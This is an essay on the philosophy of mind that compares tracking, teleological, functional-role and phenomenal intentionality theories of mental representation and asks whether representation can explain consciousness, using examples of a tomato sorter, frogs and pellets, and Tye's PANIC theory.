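Ruth Millikan explained a representation's content by how a system uses it. As Mendelovici and Bourget describe her theory, a representation represents the condition that must hold for its consumer, the system that uses it, to perform its proper function. A system's proper function is what it did in ancestral organisms that led natural selection to favour it.

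Suppose that rabbits thump the ground when startled and that others bolt for their burrows when they hear it. Bolting evolved because it saved rabbits from predators, and it could do that only when there was a predator nearby. The thump therefore represents a predator nearby, and it misrepresents if there is none. This may be true even if nine thumps in ten are false alarms, since missing a fox is much worse for a rabbit than running for nothing. Dretske's early theory could not allow this, and such a case would be awkward for any theory that relies on how reliably a signal occurs with its cause.

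According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Mental Representation*, most theorists recognise imperative content as well as indicative content, which informs its recipient of something. A rabbit's thump might have the indicative content "there is a predator nearby" or the imperative content "run". There may be no difference between the two in such a simple system, or in the case of the voltage that opens the flap.

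Karen Neander kept the appeal to biological functions but returned to the input side. Roughly, she held that a perceptual state represents whatever the system has the function of responding to by producing that state. She defended the appeal to functions by pointing to scientific practice. Scientists often infer how normal vision works from what goes wrong after brain damage, as a review of her 2017 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews reports. Neander argued that in doing so they already rely on a notion of function that allows for malfunction and a notion of representation that allows for error.

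On all these biological theories, two systems can be exactly alike today and differ in what they represent. If a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of Ruth formed in a swamp by chance, it could walk to the packing plant and sort tomatoes as well as she does. But it would have no ancestors and would have learned nothing, so nothing in it would have a biological function, and by Millikan's theory it would represent nothing. Mendelovici and Bourget find this conclusion absurd, but Millikan accepts it. The first premise is compatible with either view, provided that we count history among the facts about what a system does, as Chalmers is willing to.

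### Having the right role

A functional-role theorist says that a state gets its content from its whole pattern of causes and effects, including its effects on other mental states. The clearest examples are logical concepts. Suppose Ruth believes that a tomato is red and also believes that it is soft. Together, these beliefs lead her to a third, from which she can infer either of the first two. If some element of her thinking always combines beliefs in this way, it plausibly means "and", even though there is nothing in the packing plant for it to detect. Her concept of ripeness has a similar but messier role. When a tomato is red and soft, she judges it ripe, which leads her to expect it to be sweet and to put it in the ripe crate.

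Error is harder to account for. Suppose Ruth also tends to infer that a tomato is ripe from its large size. This bad inference is part of the concept's role in her thinking. If the whole role fixes the content, then "ripe" in her mind partly means "large", and she is never wrong to make the inference. The theorist must therefore say which parts of the role fix the content and which are mistakes. The theorist might appeal to the inferences Ruth would make in ideal conditions, or to those the concept has the function of supporting, but then faces the same questions as Fodor and Millikan.

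In *The Phenomenal Intentionality Research Program*, Kriegel groups functional-role theories with informational and teleological ones. He thinks proponents of all three look for a relation between the brain and the world that a natural scientist could accept, and treat it as the source of all content.

### The frog and the pellet

A frog shoots out its tongue when something small and dark moves past. In a pond, this usually gets it a fly. The frog also snaps at small dark pellets that an experimenter flicks past it, and the same state of its visual system triggers the tongue in both cases. When the frog snaps at a pellet, does it misrepresent the pellet as a fly, or does it correctly represent something small, dark and moving?

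Millikan's theory seems to imply that the frog is mistaken, because snapping helped its ancestors to survive only when they caught food. Neander's theory favours the answer that the frog is not mistaken. Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, reports that Neander thinks a toad's visual system represents moving, wormlike things. The case is harder still for Dretske. In the frog's natural surroundings, its visual state indicates flies, food, and small dark moving things, and it is unclear which of these it has the function of indicating. The learning machine has the same problem. The machine rewarded the colour sensor when there was plenty of sugar, and the sensor indicates sweet tomatoes as well as red ones. If it fires for a red tomato with hardly any sugar, this is an error if it represents sweet tomatoes but not if it represents red ones.

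Buckner thinks Dretske faces a dilemma here. If indicating requires perfect correlation, the content may be determinate, but the animal cannot realistically make mistakes while it is learning. If a looser correlation is enough, mistakes are possible, but the state then correlates with many things, and nothing determines which of them it represents. Godfrey-Smith (1992) had already argued in *Indication and adaptation* that Dretske's attempt to combine correlation with function fails, though he thought the failure pointed the way to a better theory.

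Shea, in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, chooses between possible contents by asking which of the conditions that go with a state cause the behaviour to persist. Suppose a rat gets to food by setting off in a certain direction from a certain place in a maze. A cell in its brain fires at that place, which also has a little black dot on the floor. The rat learns the route because of where it is, and the dot contributes only as a clue to its location. The cell therefore represents the place. Similarly, the frog survives because it catches flies, not because they are black. To explain its survival by its catching little black things, we would have to add that most little black things in the pond are flies. So the frog represents a fly, and it makes an error when it snaps at a pellet.

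Shea admits that some indeterminacy remains, because it may be unclear whether the cause of survival is a fly or a nutritious flying object. That seems tolerable, but his way of choosing between contents is harder to defend against Neander. They could agree about all the causes and effects in a frog's life and still disagree about what the frog represents, because he looks for what explains the success of the behaviour and she looks for what the visual system has the function of responding to. Shea thinks that our intuitions about such cases are worth almost nothing as evidence. If so, neither further observation of the frog nor intuition is likely to decide between them. The choice depends on what we want the notion of content to explain.

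Buckner suggests that what a state represents depends on its future rather than its past. Some animals predict what they will perceive next, and revise their representations when the prediction fails. On his account, such a state represents whatever this process tends to make it track better over time. Suppose a third sorting machine predicts the sugar reading for each tomato and changes how it uses its sensors after every bad prediction. It starts with colour and gradually learns to discount hard red tomatoes. Its state represents sweetness because that is what it is learning to track, so it was in error when it fired for a red tomato with little sugar. This account is attractive for systems that learn from their mistakes, but it gives no reason to attribute the content "fly" to an animal that snaps at pellets all day and never improves. Buckner himself thinks that the more modest contents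 look most promising for frogs.

### Egan's deflationary view

In her Brains Blog precis of *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025), Frances Egan denies that a state needs any special relation to a thing to represent it. She holds that the same kind of state could have had a different content or none, and that we always attribute content for some practical purpose.

On Egan's view, a complete theory of how the frog catches flies would specify the mathematical function that its visual system computes, the steps of the computation, and the neurons that carry them out. It would also describe the frog's normal environment, including the correlation between its neural states and the flies around it. Such a theory would explain in causal terms why the frog usually gets fed. Saying that a state represents a fly adds an informal description, which Egan calls a gloss. The gloss is useful because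 it lets us sort the frog's snaps into successes and mistakes, but different glosses suit different questions. We may say that the state represents a fly if we want to understand the frog's place in the ecology of the pond, food if we are interested in its survival, or a small dark moving thing if we are interested in how the mechanism works.

Orlandi objects that even if we can't say exactly what a toad's neurons represent, it doesn't follow that they represent nothing or that the answer depends entirely on our interests. Some attributions are clearly worse than others because of how the mechanism works and where the animal lives. This seems right as far as it goes, since we couldn't make a toad's neurons represent prices just by being interested in prices. Egan can reply that the causal facts limit which glosses are useful, but her view then differs much less from realism about content.

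Among other recent criticisms, *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience* (2025) argues that content is part of the explanation in some areas of neuroscience. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, doubt that Egan can comfortably treat neural representations as real but their content as a matter of convenience. A commenter on Egan's summary objected that calling something a "prey-catching mechanism" already interprets what the frog is doing. Egan replied that scientists do use content to describe the ability they want to explain, but that their explanation need not mention content.

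Egan's reply works for the frog, but scientists have minds too, and if content depends on the purposes of the people who attribute it, we should ask what gives those purposes their content. Egan also treats everyday talk of people's beliefs as a gloss, so she would presumably say that the content of these purposes depends on somebody's purposes too. Then either the regress never ends or some purposes have content that doesn't depend on anyone attributing it.

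### Is functional representation too cheap?

In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), William Ramsey raises a different worry, that these theories find representations where there are none. According to *Representation Re-construed*, he argues that cognitive scientists often rely on a causal "receptor notion" of representation that has absurd consequences. A Venus flytrap, for example, shuts when an insect brushes against the hairs inside it. The hairs respond to insects, they evolved because they did so, and the plant behaves in a way that suits the presence of an insect. If this is enough for representation, then the plant represents insects.

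Ramsey proposes that we stop talking about representation in most such cases. According to Sprevak's review of his book, Ramsey thinks we could redescribe many so-called representations as causal relays, and cognitive science would go on much as before. On this view, the hairs pass on a signal, and we gain nothing by adding that the signal is about anything.

In his replies to reviewers, Shea answers an objection from Egan that is similar to Ramsey's, though he doesn't mention Ramsey by name. Egan says that correlations between states and surroundings can explain an animal's success without any mention of content. Shea agrees that correlations are easy to find. He requires only that a state raise the probability of some condition, as the sorting machine's circuit does when its firing raises the probability of a red tomato from 50% to 97%. His other conditions are more demanding. The system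 must bring about some outcome robustly, and a process such as learning or natural selection must have stabilised the behaviour because of that outcome. If there are several internal states, they must also combine in a way that matches how things combine in the world. In one of his examples, a state that correlates with the colour of a surface and another that correlates with motion at a point together produce a state that correlates with the direction in which a whole object is moving. Shea thinks that these conditions occur together often enough in nature to be worth naming, and that attributing content then explains why some of the outcomes count as successes, which correlations do not.

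This is a good reply to the claim that content is always idle, but it is less clear how many simple cases it excludes. Natural selection produced the flytrap's behaviour, so that behaviour meets at least one of the conditions. Shea says the frog's reflex may need something added before it meets all of them. Perhaps we should expect borderline cases between relays and representations.

A less demanding definition of representation makes the first premise of the argument from representation more plausible and the second less plausible. If a system can represent a thing just by responding to it, then explaining the system's responses explains its representations. But then flytraps represent insects, and it becomes very hard to believe that explaining representation explains consciousness. Shea adds conditions that make representation rarer and more interesting. These conditions still concern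 causes, effects and history, so they don't make the first premise any less plausible.

### How secure is the first premise?

These accounts appeal to probabilities, laws, causes, learning, natural selection, inference and computation, and none of them mentions experience. Mary could learn all of this in her black-and-white room. She could work out that the circuit fires for 98% of the red tomatoes, that the sugar reading strengthened its link to the flap, and that catching flies kept frogs alive. She might still wonder whether Shea or Neander is right about the frog, but not because she is missing a fact about the frog.

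A tracking theorist might say that Mary could not deduce what the frog represents by reasoning alone, because a theory of content is an empirical discovery, like the discovery that water is H2O. But if Chalmers is right that Mary could deduce the facts about water too, the theory's being empirical would not prevent the deduction. Chalmers has long accepted the first premise, at least for the notion of representation that cognitive scientists use. In *Two Materialisms*, a message to an online discussion, Chalmers (1992) agreed that representation reduces to function but said he could not see how consciousness could reduce to either.

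Indeterminacy makes the premise false only if a state has one definite content that all the functional facts together do not settle. If there is no fact about whether the frog represents flies or small dark things, functions leave nothing about its content unexplained. If Egan is right, we can explain why each gloss is useful for its purpose. There is little reason to believe that the frog's state has such a definite content. It is easier to believe that Ruth's thought does, since she seems to know that she is thinking about a tomato and not a small red moving thing. Some philosophers conclude that her experience must help to fix what she is thinking about. If they are right, functions alone do not explain all of her representations.

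Several objections to tracking theories also start from experience. For example, Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, argues that there may be no colours, in which case our colour experiences are always wrong in the same way, and that tracking theories have trouble allowing for this. On such a theory, a state that reliably occurs with a certain way of reflecting light correctly represents that way of reflecting light. A tracking theorist interested only in how Ruth sorts tomatoes can accept this result, but it seems mistaken when we compare it with how tomatoes look to her.

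Mendelovici and Bourget note that some philosophers identify what they are trying to explain by starting with what they notice in their own minds, such as the way a cup looks blue, while others start with the states we posit to explain behaviour, in everyday life or in cognitive science. If we start with behaviour, the first premise is about as secure as philosophical premises get, even though nobody has produced a theory of content that most philosophers accept. If we start with how things look to us, the theories' failure to match those appearances counts against the premise, but then we are asking about phenomenal representation.

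## Phenomenal representation

By Chalmers's definition, Ruth phenomenally represents a tomato when she has a conscious experience as of one. The definition doesn't explain why having an experience should count as representing anything. The ink that spells "tomato" on a crate represents tomatoes only because of how people use the word. An experience may be like the ink, a quality in Ruth's mind that stands for tomatoes only because of its connections with them. If so, phenomenal representation is just functional representation by means of something conscious. But if an experience represents by its own nature, Ruth has a kind of representation that her zombie twin lacks.

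### Accuracy and phenomenal character

In 1998, Charles Siewert argued that what an experience is like is enough to make it accurate or inaccurate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016) reconstructs his argument. Suppose you have an experience of the kind people have when it looks to them as if there is something X-shaped in a certain position. Roughly, the argument runs:

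1. If you have an experience with that character, then it looks to you as if something X-shaped is there, and it looks that way because your experience has that character.
2. If it looks to you as if something X-shaped is there, then you are accurate if there is such a thing and inaccurate if there isn't.
3. So the character of your experience makes you accurate or inaccurate, depending on what is there.

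A state that does this has content, since content fixes the conditions under which a state is accurate. Chalmers adds that any other visual experience with the same phenomenal character would plausibly be accurate in roughly the same conditions.

One objection is that people who have such an experience always interpret it, and that the interpretation supplies the accuracy conditions. Siewert argues at length against this, and the comparison with ink helps to show why. An X on paper can be a letter, a kiss or a multiplication sign, and it looks the same in each case. It is much harder to imagine an experience exactly like yours that, interpreted differently, would be accurate if there were only something round in front of you. You could agree with a friend to treat the experience as a signal that something round is behind the door, but it would still look to you as if something X-shaped were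 in front of you.

Brie Gertler raised a different objection. Siewert notices that character and content go together, and concludes that the content comes from the character. But they might go together because the character comes from the content, which is roughly what Dretske believes. This is a good objection to Siewert's claim about which comes first, but a much weaker one to the claim that no experience could have that character without having that content, which is all Chalmers needs.

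### Phenomenal duplicates

Ruth's zombie twin shares all her functions but none of her experiences. In 2002, Terence Horgan and John Tienson considered roughly the reverse case, a creature whose experiences match hers throughout its life, however else it may differ. They argued that such a phenomenal duplicate must represent much of what she represents.

Horgan and Tienson began with perception. When you see a red pen on a table, you see the red as a property of the pen and the pen as being at a certain place in a room. The room and the positions of things in it are part of what the experience is like, so anyone with the same experience would also represent a red thing at a certain place. Horgan and Tienson then extended the argument to beliefs. When Ruth sees a tomato, she also has a feeling of accepting that it is there. Her duplicate has the same experience and feeling, so it seems to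 believe this too. They thought that even wondering whether to cook meatloaf for dinner has its own experiential character, and that the duplicate would therefore share many of Ruth's thoughts about things she can't see.

Suppose the duplicate is a brain in a vat, and a computer gives it the same signals that Ruth's brain gets from her eyes. The brain has never been near a tomato. If it still has her experiences, we would naturally say that it seems to see a tomato and is mistaken. Kriegel imagines a disembodied soul that has experiences just like ours in an otherwise empty world, and thinks that parts of its inner life would represent the same things as ours do.

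Robert Wilson objected that our intuitions about brains in vats are theoretical, and that many opponents will reject them. These opponents may well deny that the brain in the vat would have Ruth's experiences. Dretske could deny this, since he thinks experience depends on a creature's history and environment. But he could still accept that anything that had her experiences would share their content, because on his theory the character of an experience consists in what it represents.

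The extension to thought is less secure. Horgan and Tienson's best-known evidence for it includes the sentence "Visiting relatives can be boring", which can be about going to see relatives or about relatives who come to stay. You hear the same words in your head either way, but Horgan and Tienson claim that the two thoughts feel different. Their opponents reply that the difference lies in the mental images that go with each reading, such as a long drive or a crowded spare room. Wilson tried an experiment on himself. He thought that George Bush was President, and noticed images of a televised speech. After a short break he had the same thought again and noticed nothing distinctive. If he is right, thoughts with the same content can differ in character. He may still be wrong about the first step, but his experiment is not evidence against it, and the first step is enough for the case of Ruth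 and the tomato.

### Content and manner

Chalmers used these arguments in his case for representationalism. He defined a pure representational property as the property of representing a certain content, such as that something red and round is ahead. An impure representational property is the property of representing a content in a certain manner, for example visually, or in a way that lets one report it.

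He then asked which of these properties entail which phenomenal properties, and vice versa. Here "entails" means only "necessitates", so the connection need not be a priori.

Chalmers thinks the character of a perceptual experience plausibly entails that the experience has a certain content, for the reasons Siewert, Horgan and Tienson gave.

Representing that content does not seem to entail having an experience with that character, because a standing belief or an early stage of visual processing can represent the same content without any experience. People seem able to represent most contents, and perhaps all of them, unconsciously. Chalmers says that hardly anyone still denies that unconscious states can represent things, and he sees no strong reason to believe that there are special contents that only conscious states can represent.

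Identity requires entailment in both directions, so phenomenal character is not a pure representational property. Chalmers suggests that it may be an impure one, which requires representing a content in a phenomenal manner. On this view, to see the tomato is to phenomenally represent that something red and round is ahead, along with everything else the experience represents. The unconscious states are then no longer counterexamples, because they represent the content in some other manner.

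There could still be a counterexample of another kind, in which two experiences differ in character but phenomenally represent the same content. Their character would then not be just a matter of phenomenally representing that content. You might both see and hear that there is something on your left, but Chalmers points out that the full contents of these experiences usually differ, since you see the thing's colour and shape and hear the sound it makes. He finds cases of attention more difficult. Suppose you look at two red points of light and shift your attention from one to the other. Your experience changes, but it is not obvious that you now represent the lights any differently. Perhaps you represent one of them as more salient. If not, Chalmers would treat the difference as part of the manner of representation, and say that you now attentively represent one of the lights.

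We could deal with any counterexample in this way, which makes the view very hard to refute, but each addition leaves less of the character for the content to explain. The most important part of the manner, the word "phenomenally", just means that the state is conscious. A representationalist who wants to reduce consciousness has to replace that word, as Dretske and Tye try to do with functional conditions.

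We can also ask which content phenomenal duplicates share. Suppose that Ruth has a duplicate on another planet, where the things that look red to her reflect light quite differently from our tomatoes. It would be strange if one of them saw colours correctly and the other got them wrong all her life. But if both see colours correctly, they can't both represent the same way of reflecting light.

Chalmers's solution starts from Frege's distinction between sense and reference. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" both refer to Venus, but the first picks it out as something we see in the evening sky and the second as something we see in the morning sky. Ruth's experience and her duplicate's pick out different properties in the same way. Each picks out, very roughly, whatever property normally causes experiences like this in me, and that property differs between the two planets. Neither Ruth nor her duplicate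 needs to think about causes for her experience to have this content. Since this condition refers to experience, experience appears twice in Chalmers's theory, in the manner of representation and in the content. He doesn't claim that the theory reduces consciousness to anything else.

### Pautz's definition

Pautz (2020), in *Representationalism About Consciousness*, complains that representationalists have never adequately explained what they mean by "phenomenally represent", and that this has made their view hard to assess. He defines the phrase the way philosophers of science define terms for things a theory postulates. Before anyone had seen Neptune, for example, an astronomer could have defined "Neptune" as the planet disturbing the orbit of Uranus. People would have known what the word meant and what would show that there was no such planet. Astronomers later used "Vulcan" for a planet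 that was supposed to be disturbing the orbit of Mercury, but it turned out not to exist.

Pautz defines phenomenal representation as the one relation, if there is one, that meets three conditions:

1. Having an experience with a certain character consists in standing in this relation to certain perceptible properties. Pautz calls this the character role.
2. Anyone who stands in this relation to a property is thereby able to have beliefs about things having that property, and to know what the property is like. This is the cognitive-access role.
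3. A person can stand in this relation to a property even if nothing nearby has it. Pautz calls this neutrality.

Suppose you hallucinate a blue ball. As with Bertie's after-image, nothing in the room or in your brain has the colour and shape you experience, but you are still somehow related to blueness and roundness. If Pautz is right, your hallucination consists in your being related to these and other properties, such as being in front of you. By contrast, you could guess with your eyes shut that a blue ball was in front of you without it seeming to you that one was there.

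The second condition is easiest to understand with an unfamiliar shape. Someone with Charles Bonnet syndrome, which involves vivid hallucinations, might hallucinate a shape so intricate that she could never have imagined it. While the hallucination lasts, she can wonder whether anything really has that shape. Pautz thinks a good theory of experience must explain how the hallucination makes this possible.

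Some philosophers would deny that any relation meets all three conditions. According to the sense-datum theory, when you hallucinate a blue ball, something non-physical really is blue and round. A sense-datum theorist could accept the first two conditions but not the third. Pautz replies with the waterfall illusion. If you look at a waterfall for a while and then at a rock, the rock seems to stay still, but you also seem to see upward movement. It is hard to say whether the non-physical thing that corresponds to the rock is moving. A representationalist can say that you represent the rock as still and also represent something in the same place as moving.

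John Campbell objected that representationalism, as Pautz defines it, explains nothing. If we ask why you have an experience as of a ball, the answer seems to be that you stand in whatever relation having such an experience consists in. Pautz replies that the theory is meant only to state what having an experience is, and that we still have to find out what explains it. This is a fair reply, but it means that representationalism alone does not advance the materialist's project very far, since it doesn't explain why Ruth stands in the relation.

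Pautz's definition also differs from Chalmers's. For Chalmers, Ruth phenomenally represents a tomato as long as she has an experience as of one, whatever that involves. For Pautz, she does so only if representationalism is true. But his definition does not imply that the relation is non-physical, so Dretske could accept it and say that the relation is a kind of tracking.

Other authors use similar phrases differently. Brian Loar uses "phenomenal intentionality" to mean only that an experience seems to be directed at something, which he thinks doesn't by itself determine what would make the experience true. "Phenomenal representation" could also mean a representation of an experience, such as Ruth's belief that she has a headache, but neither Chalmers nor Pautz means that.

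### Papineau's denial

In 2004, Chalmers wasn't sure whether anyone denied that visual experiences have content. David Papineau denies at least that they have it by their nature. Pautz reports that Papineau identifies experiences with internal physical states. On Papineau's view, when Ruth sees a round tomato, her experience involves a neural property that he calls "round*", which isn't a shape. If a brain came into existence by accident and spent its whole life in a vat, having all of Ruth's experiences, Papineau's view implies that it could think about round* and other neural properties but not about roundness.

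Pautz thinks this conflicts with the obvious fact that we can't fully describe what it is like to see the tomato without mentioning its shape. Someone who agrees with Papineau could reply that Ruth has been looking at round things and picking them up since she was a baby, so she naturally describes the experience by mentioning its usual cause. This explains her description, but it is less convincing as an account of how things look to her. Papineau's view seems to imply that a creature could have exactly her experience even if it didn't look to the creature as if anything round was there. That is very hard to imagine, although a lifelong association might make it hard to imagine even if it were possible.

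If Papineau is right, experiences are like ink. Ruth's experience may represent a tomato, but only because of how it is connected to tomatoes. The argument from representation then fails for a simpler reason than equivocation, which is that Ruth's experience does not consist in representing anything. We could explain everything about how she represents the tomato without explaining why she has the experience. This is no problem for Papineau's materialism, because he identifies experiences directly with physical states.

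### Two senses or one phenomenon?

When Chalmers says that the argument from representation equivocates, he treats "represents" as having two senses, like "bank". A geographer's theory of river banks can't conflict with an economist's theory of savings banks, because they are about different things. A tracking theorist may think that "represents" is more like "water". People once disagreed about whether water was an element or a compound, and both sides were talking about the same stuff. Likewise, on the tracking theorist's view, there is just one phenomenon of representation, Ruth's experience is an example of it, and philosophers have rival theories about what it is.

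If the tracking theorist is right, the argument does not equivocate, but its first premise becomes much harder to defend. The sorting machine made that premise plausible. But if Ruth's seeing a tomato is another example of the same phenomenon, functions have to explain that too, just as a theory of water has to be right about the sea as well as rainwater. Nobody who doubts that functions explain experience will simply grant that they explain Ruth's. So the tracking theorist still needs an argument for the bridge premise.

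Whether there is one phenomenon or two depends partly on how we decide what we are talking about. Mendelovici and Bourget (2022), in *Consciousness and Intentionality*, define intentionality by examples, as whatever we notice in our thoughts and visual experiences that tempts us to say they are "about" things. They leave out beliefs we aren't currently thinking about, because we can't introspect them in the same way. They admit that this choice is terminological, and that with a different one we might count more states as intentional. But once we have chosen our examples, it is a real question whether what goes on in the sorting machine is the same kind of thing.

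### The phenomenal intentionality theory

Mendelovici and Bourget defend a version of the phenomenal intentionality theory, which holds that all genuine representation either is phenomenal representation or derives from it. Kriegel notes that tracking theorists also allow words and pictures to have derived content, but trace that content back to tracking rather than to experience.

John Searle and Kriegel accept the moderate version of the theory, on which an unconscious state can represent something, but only because it is suitably related to conscious states. Mendelovici and Bourget prefer the strong version, on which only phenomenal states have intentionality, and whatever else we call representation is something different.

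One argument for the theory is that its rivals get content wrong. Suppose that red tomatoes are disposed to reflect mainly light at about 650 nanometres. If Ruth's colour experience represents what it tracks, it presumably represents this disposition. But Mendelovici and Bourget say that the redness she sees is vivid and warm and isn't a disposition, so her experience must represent a different property. A tracking theorist could reply that "vivid" and "warm" describe how she reacts to the colour, and that a disposition need not look like one. Mendelovici and Bourget think that nobody would say such things except to save the tracking theory. That seems unfair to the first reply, since people also call a colour cheerful without thinking that the colour itself feels cheerful.

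They have a more formal argument against functional-role theories. Suppose Ruth has a mental name A for a certain red tomato, a mental name B for a certain green one, and a concept RED that applies to the red one but not to the green one. We can reinterpret her symbols by swapping the two tomatoes throughout, so that A stands for the green tomato, B stands for the red one, and RED applies to the green tomato but not to the red one. The thought "A is RED" is still true, and "B is RED" is still false. All her other thoughts about the tomatoes keep their truth values too, and if we change nothing about how her symbols apply in other possible situations, the same inferences remain valid. Her inferences therefore don't determine that RED applies to the red tomato.

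A functional-role theorist could add that RED is connected to the colour experiences that red tomatoes cause. But if those experiences get their content from what they track, the first argument applies again. Mendelovici and Bourget think that experience solves the problem, because the character of seeing red matches the colour that the experience represents.

Searle's argument concerns the way we represent a thing. Lois Lane can admire Superman without admiring Clark Kent, although they are the same man, because she represents him in two ways. Searle thought that no unconscious physical or functional fact could determine which way she was representing him. He concluded that an unconscious state can represent something only if it is a disposition to have conscious states. Robert Van Gulick replied that Searle's notion of a way of representing already includes consciousness, and that the argument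 fails if we use a more neutral notion.

Arguments of this kind can conflict with materialism. Suppose that what Ruth represents is perfectly definite, and that her consciousness determines it but the physical facts, even taken together, do not. Then the physical facts don't determine her consciousness either, and materialism is false. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, anyone with good reason to believe in materialism will reject the claim that the physical facts don't determine content. The phenomenal intentionality theory itself is compatible with materialism. If consciousness turned out to be a kind of tracking, all representation could come from consciousness and also from tracking.

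The theory does, however, undermine the materialist's strategy of explaining representation first. If the moderate version is true, a full explanation of why the high voltage in the sorting machine represents a red tomato would have to mention someone's conscious states, perhaps those of the engineer who built it. We would then need to understand consciousness to understand representation, so explaining consciousness in terms of representation would be circular. If the strong version is true, the voltage doesn't represent anything in the sense in which Ruth's experience does. "Represents" is then ambiguous, much as "light" was in the argument about feathers.

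### Unconscious belief and cognitive science

The most obvious objection to the theory is that much representation seems to be unconscious. Ruth believes that her shift ends at six even when she is thinking about something else. Cognitive scientists also say that her brain represents edges early in vision and represents rules of grammar that she could never state.

For Searle, Ruth's belief about her shift is a disposition to have conscious thoughts. But Christopher Peacocke pointed out that such dispositions are not enough for belief. A man may sincerely think, whenever the question comes up, that women are as capable as men, and yet treat his female colleagues as if they were not. We would naturally say that he has sexist beliefs he isn't aware of. Galen Strawson's view is more radical. He agrees that Ruth is disposed to have certain conscious thoughts, but denies that having the belief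 involves being in any state with content.

Mendelovici answers that what we believe depends on what we are disposed to say we believe after enough reflection. Woodward, in *Primer, proposal, and paradigm*, objects that beliefs can affect us in ways that have nothing to do with what we would say about them. In one experiment, people listened to a recording in which the start of a word was missing. They reported hearing "wheel" when the "-eel" was on the axle and "peel" when it was on the orange. They didn't consciously work this out. Woodward concludes that their beliefs about axles and oranges influenced what they heard because of what those beliefs represented, and would have done so whatever they were disposed to say about themselves. He still accepts the phenomenal intentionality theory. He suggests that conscious thinking "programs" the brain by leaving behind structures that encode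 what we thought and can then work without consciousness.

Mendelovici and Bourget are more conciliatory toward cognitive scientists. They agree that unconscious states track things in the world and have functional roles, and that calling them representations can be useful. They deny only that such representation is the same kind of thing as the intentionality we notice when we introspect. A scientist who studies early vision could accept this view without changing any experiments.

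But the conciliatory answer is harder to defend when conscious and unconscious states seem to have the same content. You could consciously reason that a thing on an axle is probably a wheel. The listeners' brains seem to have used the same information to reach the same conclusion. If the conscious thought and the unconscious state both represent that wheels go on axles, they share something other than consciousness. Mendelovici and Bourget could say that the two states have similar functional roles and that only the thought has intentionality. They would then have to say that the shared role explains why both lead to "wheel", which makes it harder to see what the thought's intentionality contributes.

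Woodward suspects the disagreement between the two versions of the theory is largely about words. Searle distinguishes original from derived intentionality, while Mendelovici distinguishes intentionality from derived representation, and both think the distinction they are drawing is deep. Part of the dispute over whether "represents" has two senses may also be about words. Whether we call what the sorting machine does "representation" matters little, as long as we don't assume that whatever explains it also explains Ruth's experience.

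### Chalmers's own view

Chalmers has more sympathy with the phenomenal intentionality theorists than with Dretske and Tye, but he doesn't think that consciousness is more fundamental than representation. To explain all representation in terms of consciousness, we would have to describe experiences without mentioning what they represent. If you try to say what it is like to see a tomato without mentioning anything red, round or in front of you, there is very little left to say. Chalmers also sees little hope of explaining consciousness in terms of a kind of representation that we can understand without mentioning consciousness. He concludes that consciousness and representation are intertwined "all the way down to the ground", and that neither is more fundamental.

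His distinction between content and manner gives us another way to understand the charge of equivocation. Ruth can represent that there is something red ahead both consciously and unconsciously, and "represents" may mean the same thing in both cases, just as "travels" does whether she goes to work by bus or on foot. Even if functions explain how Ruth represents the tomato, they don't explain her experience unless they also explain why she represents it phenomenally. If the materialist's second premise is about representing in general, it is false, because unconscious states represent things too. If it is about representing phenomenally, it may be true, but the first premise doesn't cover that kind of representing. So the materialist still needs the bridge premise, even if "represents" has only one meaning.

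Chalmers leaves open whether we can understand even the shared notion of representation without mentioning experience. If we can't, a functional account would fail to explain how Ruth represents the tomato at all, not only why she does so consciously.

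## Attempts to reduce phenomenal to functional representation

Tye, Dretske and Lycan each describe a kind of functional representation that they think is enough for experience. If any of them is right, the materialist has the missing bridge premise. All three theories assume that experience is a kind of representation, and the best-known argument for this starts from what we notice when we attend to our own experiences.

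### How much transparency proves

Harman imagined a woman called Eloise looking at a tree. The green of the leaves, the brown of the trunk and the shape of the whole all seem to her to be features of the tree. Harman predicted that if you try to turn your attention from a tree to your experience of it, you will find only more features of the tree, such as its position relative to you. Philosophers call experience transparent because we seem to look straight through it to the world.

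The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy extends the argument to hallucination. Suppose Ruth sees a real tomato in good light and hallucinates an identical one to its right. The red on the right looks the same to her as the red on the left. If the red on the left is the colour of a tomato, it is natural to say the red on the right is too, except that this second tomato doesn't exist. So her experience represents a tomato that isn't there.

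This makes it very plausible that visual experience represents things, but hardly anyone denies that. A representationalist has to show that there is nothing more to phenomenal character than representation, which takes two more premises. One is that if Ruth's experience had any other qualities that mattered, she could find them by introspection. The other is that she never finds any, however hard she tries.

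Critics say introspection does reveal features of experience itself. When Ruth looks at the tomatoes without her glasses, the blur seems to belong to her seeing, not to the edges of the tomatoes. Tye replied that someone looking at a blurred painting represents a fuzzy edge and exactly where it is, whereas blurry vision gives less information about where a sharp edge is. Amy Kind compared experience to a window pane, which we usually look through but can see if we try. In *Representationalism About Consciousness*, Seager and Bourget (2007) answer that we see a pane only when it has a visible feature of its own, and that experiences don't seem to have any colour, shape or sound of their own. This is persuasive for vision, but less so for pain. Lycan thinks we can introspect the awfulness of a headache as well as the bodily disorder it represents.

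Even if transparency is true, the bridge premise doesn't follow from it. When Ruth attends to her experience of a tomato, the state she attends to is already conscious. Early stages of her visual processing may represent the same red, but she can't introspect them to compare them with her experience. She may therefore learn by introspection which features her experience presents, but not what makes it an experience rather than an unconscious representation of the same features. Chalmers can accept transparency as easily as Tye can, and Kriegel has even appealed to it in support of the phenomenal intentionality theory.

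### Tye's four conditions

Chalmers sets a reductive representationalist three tasks, each to be done without mentioning experience. Tye has an answer to all of them:

1. *Analyse representation.* According to Tye, Ruth's state represents red if, in optimal conditions, she would be in that state if and only if something red was there, and because it was there.
2. *Specify the contents of experience.* Tye identifies the red that Ruth sees with a way of reflecting light. On this view, as Pautz puts it, tomatoes were already red before there were any conscious creatures to see them.
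3. *Replace the phenomenal manner of representation.* Tye replaces it with conditions on how a state's content relates to the rest of the mind.

He summed up his theory in the acronym PANIC. A state has phenomenal character if it has Poised, Abstract, Nonconceptual Intentional Content. Ruth's state as she looks at a tomato seems to qualify.

When someone sees a red tomato, her visual state has intentional content because it represents that something red and round is ahead. If a green tomato puts her in the same state at dusk, she misperceives it, because dusk is not optimal for seeing colours.

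The content of Ruth's experience is abstract because it doesn't require any particular tomato to be there. If someone swaps the tomato for an identical-looking one while she blinks, her experience has the same content as before. It could also have this content if she were hallucinating.
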